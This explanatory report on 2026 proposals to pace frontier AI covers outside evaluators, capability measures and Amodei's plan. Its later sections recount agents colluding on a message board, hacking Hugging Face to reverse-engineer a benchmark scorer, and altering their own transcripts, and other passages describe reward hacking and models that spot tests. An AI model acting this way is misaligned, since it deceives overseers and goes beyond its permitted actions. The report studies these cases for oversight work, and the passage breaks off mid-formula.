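# Pacing frontier AI: outside evaluators, common safety standards and coordination among developers

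## How frontier AI is built and who checks its safety

Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. It concerns frontier developers, the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. From mid-2026 a growing number of company heads, employees and lawmakers argued for it, and the best-known call came in September from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The proposed mechanisms are independent evaluators with access to the companies, safety standards that all leading developers share, and limits on the pace of development that rivals accept together or the law imposes. Each depends on which stages of a model's development outsiders can inspect and at which stages anyone can slow the work.

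### The companies and the evaluators

OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude. Google's DeepMind division builds the Gemini models. Meta, which owns Facebook, is known for Llama, a family of models that anyone could download. Elon Musk's xAI, now also called SpaceXAI, makes Grok.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the outside evaluator mentioned most often. It is a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, whose staff left another AI safety nonprofit to set it up in 2023, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. Apollo Research, which began in London, specialises in testing whether models deceive the people who run them. Transluce is a nonprofit that builds tools for examining how models behave. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center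 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that also test models. Each was called an "AI Safety Institute" until 2025.

### From pretraining to release

A frontier model starts as a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values. In pretraining, engineers run huge quantities of text through it. At each point the network gives a probability to every fragment of text that could come next, and the training program then shifts the values so that the fragment that did come next would have received a higher one. The usual yardstick is perplexity, which for a text of N fragments is

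exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came i-th. A perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, as unsure as someone choosing among eight equally likely continuations. Lower is better.

A large pretraining run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Pretraining is the easiest stage to detect from outside, because chips and electricity leave traces, and the easiest to cap. It also produces a number, perplexity, that companies can compare if they measure it on the same text. In late November 2026, OpenAI published how its pretraining perplexity had improved over time, asked other developers to do the same and proposed the figure as a measure for pacing, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #196*.

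A cap on pretraining would miss much of the training that follows, including reinforcement learning. In this stage the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. A developer can slow this stage by postponing a run or withdrawing risky tasks. An inspector would want to see the tasks, the scoring rules and records of what the model did, which are more commercially sensitive than a count of chips.

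The next stage is internal deployment, when the company's own staff use the model, often months before the public sees it. Rules that apply only when a product goes on sale do not cover this stage. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had three such recent models when METR studied the company in the autumn of 2026, and that their training runs finished between July and October. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at the prices it charges customers, and that the figure at the 90th percentile was $23,000. Much of this work goes into building the next model. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors, and in its "full" form no human takes part.

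Outside testing has nonetheless mostly taken place at public release, and the testers work in a hurry. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, an organisation that studies AI capabilities, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI to have five business days with the Astra model but received four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, they often need 20 business days or more. Mistakes can also become permanent at release, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall one that people have downloaded.

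### Misalignment, and four ways to check for trouble

A model is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developer did not intend. Reinforcement learning offers an easy route to this, because the score is only a stand-in for what the developer wants. Suppose the score for a coding task depends on whether the program passes a set of tests. Training may then produce a model that writes good code, or one that tampers with the tests, and the score alone does not tell them apart. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes frontier models as tending to put a good score on an evaluation ahead of their designers' wishes, most visibly in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. (An agent is a model that takes actions, such as running programs, as well as producing text.)

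Misuse is a separate problem, in which a person wants to cause harm and the model complies, so even a perfectly obedient model could be dangerous.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR there is "pretty strong evidence" that current systems do not cheat to serve any long-term goal beyond the task in front of them. That makes the misalignment seen so far somewhat less worrying, though an agent can still do plenty of damage pursuing a short-term goal.

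Outsiders have four main ways of checking, and a good result means something different in each.

A capability test measures what a model can do. For example, an evaluator might give the model a hundred hacking problems and count how many it solves. Success is firm evidence that the model has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it lacks it, because the model might have done better with better instructions, better tools or more time.

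In an alignment test, the evaluator sets up a situation in which a model could lie, cheat or escape supervision, and records what it does. Bad behaviour is more informative than good behaviour, since a model may behave well because it has recognised the test. In an open statement quoted by NPR, the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they believe no one is watching or controlling them. Mallen says more broadly that it is very hard to know whether results hold outside the test settings at all.

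An incident investigation examines something that has already gone wrong. Investigators reconstruct the event from logs, the models' written reasoning and interviews, as METR did after the Hugging Face attack. Because no one staged the event, investigators don't need to ask whether a test was realistic. However, the findings concern only one episode, and investigators depend on the records the developer kept and agreed to share.

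An audit examines a company, comparing its claims and practices with a stated standard. The company can fail even if its model is harmless. METR (2026) did something close to an audit in May, when it reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about the danger from automated research. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used its model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. METR also thought the argument overlooked how far AI could speed up research. The review is arguably closer to academic refereeing than to a strict audit, which requires a fixed standard. But it found flaws in a company's reasoning about its own safety, which no model test could have revealed.

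### How fast capability is growing

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the time people needed. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, reports that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

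That last value had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten.

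METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In its newest results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that exponential growth continues on tasks with checkable answers. The models lag on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

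Figures from inside the companies are more relevant to the case for pacing. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range, which allows for more kinds of error, is 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. It warns that the index may overstate the real gain because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

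By OpenAI's own figures, agents in October completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by task, with 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. Mother Jones notes that OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of improvement on a measure similar to METR's.

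The writer Ramez Naam interprets such data sceptically. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculates that if the required success rate is 80% instead of 50%, AI can handle real research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolations from benchmarks would predict tasks 41 times as long at Google and 33 times as long at OpenAI.

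These numbers conflict less than they seem to. An agent can finish nearly half of the three-hour tasks it receives and still be unreliable on anything longer than 15 minutes, and a research team that can easily discard its failures may gain a lot from it. It is still unclear whether faster progress on checkable tasks carries over to choosing what to research, as full recursive self-improvement would require. The evidence for a speed-up is reasonably good at one company, Anthropic, but the size of the speed-up is uncertain by a factor of about two, and the public cannot check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

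### Earlier proposals and tests, 2023 to 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter in which signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading developer did. The signatories wanted companies to spend the time writing shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused.

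Two months later three of OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed something closer to pacing. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), they suggested that the leading efforts might agree to limit growth in frontier capability to "a certain rate per year". An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would inspect any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, and smaller projects would be exempt. They didn't specify a rate or a way to measure one, but they thought tracking computing power and energy use could make inspection workable.

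Testing of frontier AI progressed sooner than limits on it. In November 2024 the US and UK institutes published their first joint evaluation, of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released the month before. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* gives the main results. The testers reported that the model solved 90% of non-expert cybersecurity tasks but 36% of apprentice-level ones. It did worse than human experts on biology research questions, but beat them in some cases when given specialist software. The testers also got past its safeguards and made it answer questions it should have refused. The evaluation was almost entirely capability testing and relied on a voluntary agreement.

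In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran alignment tests on each other's public models, with some of the external safeguards relaxed. They looked for flattery of users, attempts at self-preservation, willingness to assist misuse and the ability to undermine oversight. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic found OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own, and reported worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, mainly around misuse. OpenAI found that Claude 4 models were good at respecting the order of priority among instructions but less good at resisting attempts to break their safeguards. The exercise showed that rivals could examine each other and publish unflattering results. But both companies tested models that were already on the market, and neither could examine the other's training or the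 models it was using in-house.

### Pacing, a pause and a ban

A little arithmetic helps to separate the terms. Suppose the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, so that it grows eightfold in a year. Pacing stretches the doubling time. At eight months, the year's growth is 2.8-fold. A pause stops growth for a while and then lets it resume, and six months at a standstill followed by six at the old speed also comes to 2.8-fold. The year ends in the same place, but under pacing safety researchers have a steady supply of slightly stronger models to study, while a pause holds everything still and then returns to full speed. (Real pauses leak. Staff can go on improving methods while the chips are idle, and a pause in public release need not slow internal work at all.)

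Pacing, as Amodei (2026) describes it in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, means only that companies take enough time to make models safe and that third parties confirm it. It "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

A ban prohibits building certain kinds of AI systems and sets no date for resuming. OpenAI's leaders argued against stopping superintelligence in 2023, saying that costs were falling and the number of developers was rising, so enforcement would require something like a global surveillance regime. A pause is harder to distinguish from a ban when it ends on a condition instead of a date. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member who speaks on this in a personal capacity, wants development to pause until alignment and security are in a much better state, as thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. That pause would look much like the one in the 2023 letter if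 researchers met the condition within a year, and would amount to a ban if they never met it.

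## The September 2026 proposal to slow frontier AI

Dario Amodei came to support slowing frontier AI over the summer of 2026 because of what he saw as a sharp acceleration in AI progress and the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He still thinks slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for a pause, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time.

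1. AI systems now do enough of the work of AI development to make it much faster, and if nobody checks this, it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.
2. A group of agents as misaligned as those in the July attack, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage.
3. Researchers can learn things about misalignment from today's models that the models of 2023 could not have taught them.
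4. An extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would therefore greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers spend it on alignment.
5. Competition keeps any single company from taking that time alone.

He concludes that developers have to slow down together, in a way that outsiders can verify.

### The three steps

The plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. In the first, every frontier developer would give a team of embedded evaluators from an outside organisation such as METR continuing access close to that of an employee. The team would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess training processes as well as finished models. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would have desks in the office, access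 badges, company laptops, and roughly the permissions that internal risk teams have. Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Embedding evaluators would not in itself slow development, but without them nobody could check whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to the step without waiting for its rivals.

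In the second step, developers in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Companies would work on voluntary standards while legislators catch up. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

The third step brings in authoritarian governments, above all China's. According to The Indian Express, Amodei would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A mutual speed limit on recursive self-improvement might follow. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned part of the plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement,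 and pacing.

Sam Altman agreed with the September essay and said OpenAI would take in embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed it, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding back releases is different from what the essay proposed, because a company that withholds a model from its customers can still use it to build the next one.

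### What the employees asked for in July

Amodei had already signed a more modest statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which employees of several frontier developers published on 28 July 2026. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026) that "they don't want a pause".

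In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports 1,224 signatures a day after publication. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, put the later total above 1,300. An early breakdown reproduced by Mowshowitz shows 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of the people who listed those employers on LinkedIn. Many Meta employees also signed, while xAI was conspicuously missing. The signatories are a small minority of the workforce but include a good part of its leadership: Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

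Those who endorsed the statement disagree about slowing down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collects some of their comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wants the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company but spoke of a need to pace "at some point in the future".

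The wording made such a coalition possible. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could destroy humanity, complains that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security breaches or human extinction. thezvi agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but thinks the drafters were right to leave it that way. The signatures are therefore poor evidence of support for Amodei's September plan, but better evidence that many people who see unreleased models up close expect automated research soon enough that they want a way to slow it down.

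The letter and the essay do share the premise about competition. Anthropic had made the same point in June. NDTV's *Humans May Lose Control As AI Starts Building Itself, Warns Anthropic* reports that the company favoured having the option of a slowdown but warned that one which let the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe". The premise is also convenient for the companies because, by Amodei's own account, a coordinated slowdown would spare them the loss of commercial advantage that slowing alone would bring. This is one reason critics suspect a cartel.

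### Is AI research accelerating?

Amodei dates the acceleration to "roughly this summer" and describes progress since then as "drastically faster". The fullest figures on how AI contributes to it come from Anthropic and are self-reported. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* describes a recurring test in which a model optimises code. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

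These figures measure output rather than progress. Anthropic thinks that counting lines of code overstates the gain. In its survey of 130 employees, the typical respondent estimated a fourfold rise in output, according to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*, and the company considers that figure too high as well. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up in the models themselves is much lower. The figures cover different periods and are only loosely comparable, but progress evidently has not increased eightfold along with the amount of code. Part of the explanation may be that Anthropic's models still lag well behind people in what the company calls research taste, the judgment to decide which problems are worth solving.

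Public measures show even less acceleration. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It rose at a similar rate, about 16 points a year, between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Fist and Khan also found no recent speed-up in the index as of August, though they note that Anthropic's documentation for Mythos 5 suggests a new, steeper trend for Anthropic's models. In September, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI.

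AI could be contributing a lot even if the index is rising steadily. Ideas tend to get harder to find as a field matures, so AI assistance may be what keeps the line straight. A speed-up of 1.9 times would also fall just short of a doubling. But a drastic acceleration since the summer should have made the line visibly steeper by September, unless it is confined to models the companies have not released. On the public evidence, Amodei's description is too strong.

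Whether the speed-up can feed on itself is a further question, and it has a fairly precise answer in theory. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level. By one simple measure, the training needed to match GPT-2, it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Better algorithms affect the search for further improvements in two ways. They change how hard the next discovery is, typically making it harder. They also produce more capable models, which then help with the search. Cunningham and colleagues express the strength of each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The strength of the whole feedback is

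E = a + (b × c),

where a is the direct effect of current efficiency on the rate of discovery, b is the effect of efficiency on model capability, and c is the effect of capability on the rate of discovery. If E is greater than 1, each improvement raises the growth rate, and progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed number of researchers and chips. If E is below 1, AI still contributes, but growth fades unless the company keeps adding people or computing power.

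Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each additional point on Epoch's index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for E to exceed 1. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9% since coding agents appeared. Compounded over a year, in which the index rises 14 points, 9% gives a 3.3-fold gain in productivity and 15% gives a sevenfold gain. The estimate relies on the gains that engineers report, and if engineers generally overstate them as much as Anthropic thinks its own do, the true figure is lower. But the return per point has been rising, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

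Full automation would not guarantee one either. More capable agents add little if there are too few chips to run their experiments. A shortage of good data, or of human judgment in the parts of research that AI cannot do, would have a similar effect. Models might also get better at optimising AI benchmarks without getting much better at anything else.

The first premise is about half right. AI is speeding up the work, and its contribution is growing, but nobody has shown a runaway process. This weakens the rest of the argument less than one might expect, because acceleration mainly affects when models reach dangerous levels of capability. Models that gain a steady 14 points a year would also reach those levels, but later.

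### More capable agents, equally misaligned

The premise about catastrophic damage assumes that later swarms remain "equally misaligned". Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like July's could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation for this.

The proposal has some merit. Fist and Khan note that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have reported incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less complex, so the problem was not limited to OpenAI. AI's hacking ability is also likely to improve quickly, because a computer can check whether an attack worked. According to The Decoder, Dawn Song of Meta, who signed the letter, points to tests in which agents already find and exploit vulnerabilities in real software.

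Misalignment need not stay constant as capability grows. It could fall, because developers now have a vivid example to train and guard against, or it could become harder to detect. Defenders will also have better models. Fist and Khan think defenders might stay ahead of attackers in cybersecurity if developers let them use new models to find and patch flaws before attackers get access to those models. They are less hopeful about biology, because people can't be patched the way software can.

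Someone could fully accept this premise and still conclude that companies should fix their containment and continue at the same speed. Slowing down is the right response only if the fixes cannot keep up. Micah Carroll, an OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, fears they cannot. He expects new models every couple of weeks that significantly raise the stakes of misuse and misalignment, leaving ever smaller margins for error.

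### What would an extra year or two buy?

According to The Indian Express, Amodei wants to use the time to improve "operational excellence", work on alignment and interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model), and test models for longer. His view that today's models are useful to study is probably the strongest of the five premises. Models in 2023 could barely act as agents, so nobody could have observed a swarm of them cheating. Developers now have plenty of bad behaviour to examine, and AI can help examine it.

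The best evidence on that last point comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, two of whom work with Anthropic. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten faults in small open models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The faults included deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, write it up before seeing any result, and train the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks.

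The new method's score on each benchmark was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so they had to improve all of them. The scoring program also disqualified methods that damaged the model's general abilities. Chen and colleagues then tried the leading methods on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The top method beat the untrained model for all ten faults, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

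For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' score is the best of about 150 noisy scores, which biases it upward. Some agents also cheated, for example by secretly using benchmark data or resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a better score by chance. Monitoring caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and Chen and colleagues excluded those runs.

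Chen and colleagues deliberately chose faults that benchmarks can measure and left out problems where success is hard to recognise, such as how people can supervise a model more capable than they are. The agents' ability to fix deception in a small model over a weekend therefore does not show that the industry can do without another year. An earlier Anthropic experiment came somewhat closer to the supervision problem by having agents study whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Fist and Khan report a 97% improvement in performance, against 23% for two human researchers with a similar time budget of five to seven days. The agents were working on a problem people had set them and needed more than 800 hours of combined running time, according to Business Standard.

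Automated research could make matters worse on problems without a clear measure of success. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that such work may look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither humans nor agents notice. Developers would then be confident that the next model was safe when it was misaligned. This could happen even if the agents were honest and trying to help. Extra time is useful here mainly if people spend it checking the work, which is slow and which cheaper agents do not speed up much.

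If the best safety research depends on the newest models, a slowdown also delays the tools for that research. It can still increase the work done before a dangerous model arrives, and it adds much more if it comes late. Suppose three generations of model appear before the dangerous one, at four-month intervals, and safety researchers complete 1, 2 and 4 units of work a month with each in turn. They complete 28 units in all. Four more months with the first generation would bring the total to 32, while four more with the third would bring it to 44. One commenter whom thezvi quotes had thought slowing down was pointless until he saw how much agents sped up the best alignment researchers he knew. He now thinks six more months might decide the outcome.

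The example assumes that developers use the time for safety work, although the same agents can just as easily work on capability. It also assumes that somebody knows which generation is the last safe one. If nobody does, developers who save their delay for the most productive moment may miss that moment.

The most contested part of the argument is whether a year or two is enough. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says the group thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, even with AI helping on safety research. Amodei's concrete measures would gain much less time than that. The group estimates from its modelling, with high uncertainty, that his suggested 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Amodei maintains that the risks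 can be "very small" with the right choices, but thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this. Experiments so far show that time with current models is productive for problems researchers can already measure, but they provide little evidence of how long other problems will take.

### An outside assessment

Fist and Khan assess the employees' letter, but their conclusions also apply to much of Amodei's essay. They take seriously the claim that companies are approaching full automation of AI research, and cite a simple METR forecast that more than 99% of the tasks involved will be automated by 2032. They find it unclear how much automation has sped up progress so far. They consider the risks plausible but hard to evaluate on existing evidence. They add that a company that uses its best models internally for months before release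 could gain a dangerous amount of power over everyone else, a risk not covered by Amodei's two concerns.

They object to "pacing" mainly because it is vague. They want the government to identify the activities in automated AI research that are likely to pose severe risks, with thresholds based on careful analysis. Staff and computing power would then move from those activities into safety research, defences against cyber and biological attack, and putting existing AI to wider use. They argue that such a limit need not slow innovation overall. They also think preparation matters because an unprepared government would probably react to a crisis with a cruder measure, such as a ban on data centres.

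For now they recommend preparation, as the July signatories did. The evidence on acceleration supports preparing more firmly than it supports an immediate slowdown, because preparing makes sense as long as a runaway process is possible. The case for slowing down now depends on safety work already falling behind, and the incidents of 2026 are better evidence of that than any growth curve.

The companies could narrow the disagreement by publishing more about their own research. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that would be feasible to release: how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside each company, how each company divides its research budget among people, data, experiments and running AI models for research, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

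## What outside investigators could establish: two cases

Outsiders have probably investigated the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, more closely than any other AI incident of 2026. Two weeks before the attack, METR had published the results of a capability test of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part. In both cases, the evaluators were unusually open about what they could not find out.

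### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated the attack with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR. OpenAI asked for the analysis and set the dates it covered, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The original plan was two days on site at the end of July. After the three pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report, and describes their findings and how confident they were in them.

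METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data. OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication, and it allowed at most thirty word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text marks it. They also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

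OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of the agents' message board and the transcripts of about 1,300 agent runs, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI had encrypted and withdrawn from research use. Until their third and last visit, they had only about 285 transcripts. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of intrusion, so the investigators could not use them to estimate what share of the agents had intruded. On the last visit, they received transcripts for nearly every agent that had used the message board.

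The agreed questions were mostly about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the intrusion or the planned repairs. The security company CrowdStrike was among the advisers who helped OpenAI check what had happened on the two companies' networks, according to OpenAI (2026).

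### A grader that did not exist

The attack grew out of tests on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. An agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden string of text, the flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. Roughly 95% of those in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol with its cybersecurity filters switched off. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents assigned one of these programs looked for ways to cheat and found one another in the process.

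About 1,200 agents came to share an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. Submitting those flags would have earned them full marks, but they held back. They had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a second program to check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained a flag the wrong way. They spent days trying to fool this second program, but OpenAI had not set one up.

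The agents organised themselves to do it. One agent with a large budget handed out about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 agents in a random sample had received work that traced back to it. Others persuaded agents with little budget left to run experiments that might ruin their own tasks but would teach the group something. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several results that no single agent of similar ability would have reached. But the group never found a general way to fool the scorer, and the researchers find it hard to say how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

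The agents turned to Hugging Face because they hoped records stored there would reveal how the scorer worked. They cared more about this than about finding answers, since many were already confident that their tasks had none. About 700 agents took part in the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned task, but they believed it would help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers.

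These motives fit Alex Mallen's view that current systems cheat for the sake of the task in front of them. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their own transcripts, and about 7% succeeded in small experiments, making the record show a command the agent had not run. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents aimed to deceive the automated scorer, not people, but a human supervisor reading the altered record could be deceived just as easily.

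The counts are the most reliable of these findings. The investigators drew 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had sent them, and from this estimate that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The account of motives is less reliable. Many transcripts run to millions of tokens (fragments of text), far too long for three people to read, so agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and wrote over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents made errors that the investigators took some time to notice, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

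The investigators also could not rule out subtler tampering with the records. They do not know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, or whether those agents would have succeeded in cheating if they had kept running. The agreement did not cover some of the bigger questions, including whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced it. Cotra, speaking for herself in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack "a major warning shot" and says there may not be another.

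### One set of runs, three time horizons

METR's measurement of Sol shows how much a single number can depend on a scoring rule. The 50% time horizon comes from over a hundred tasks, which take people anything from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The curve that METR fits to a model's success rates is logistic, so it falls from near 100% on short tasks towards zero on long ones. One way to write it is

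p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

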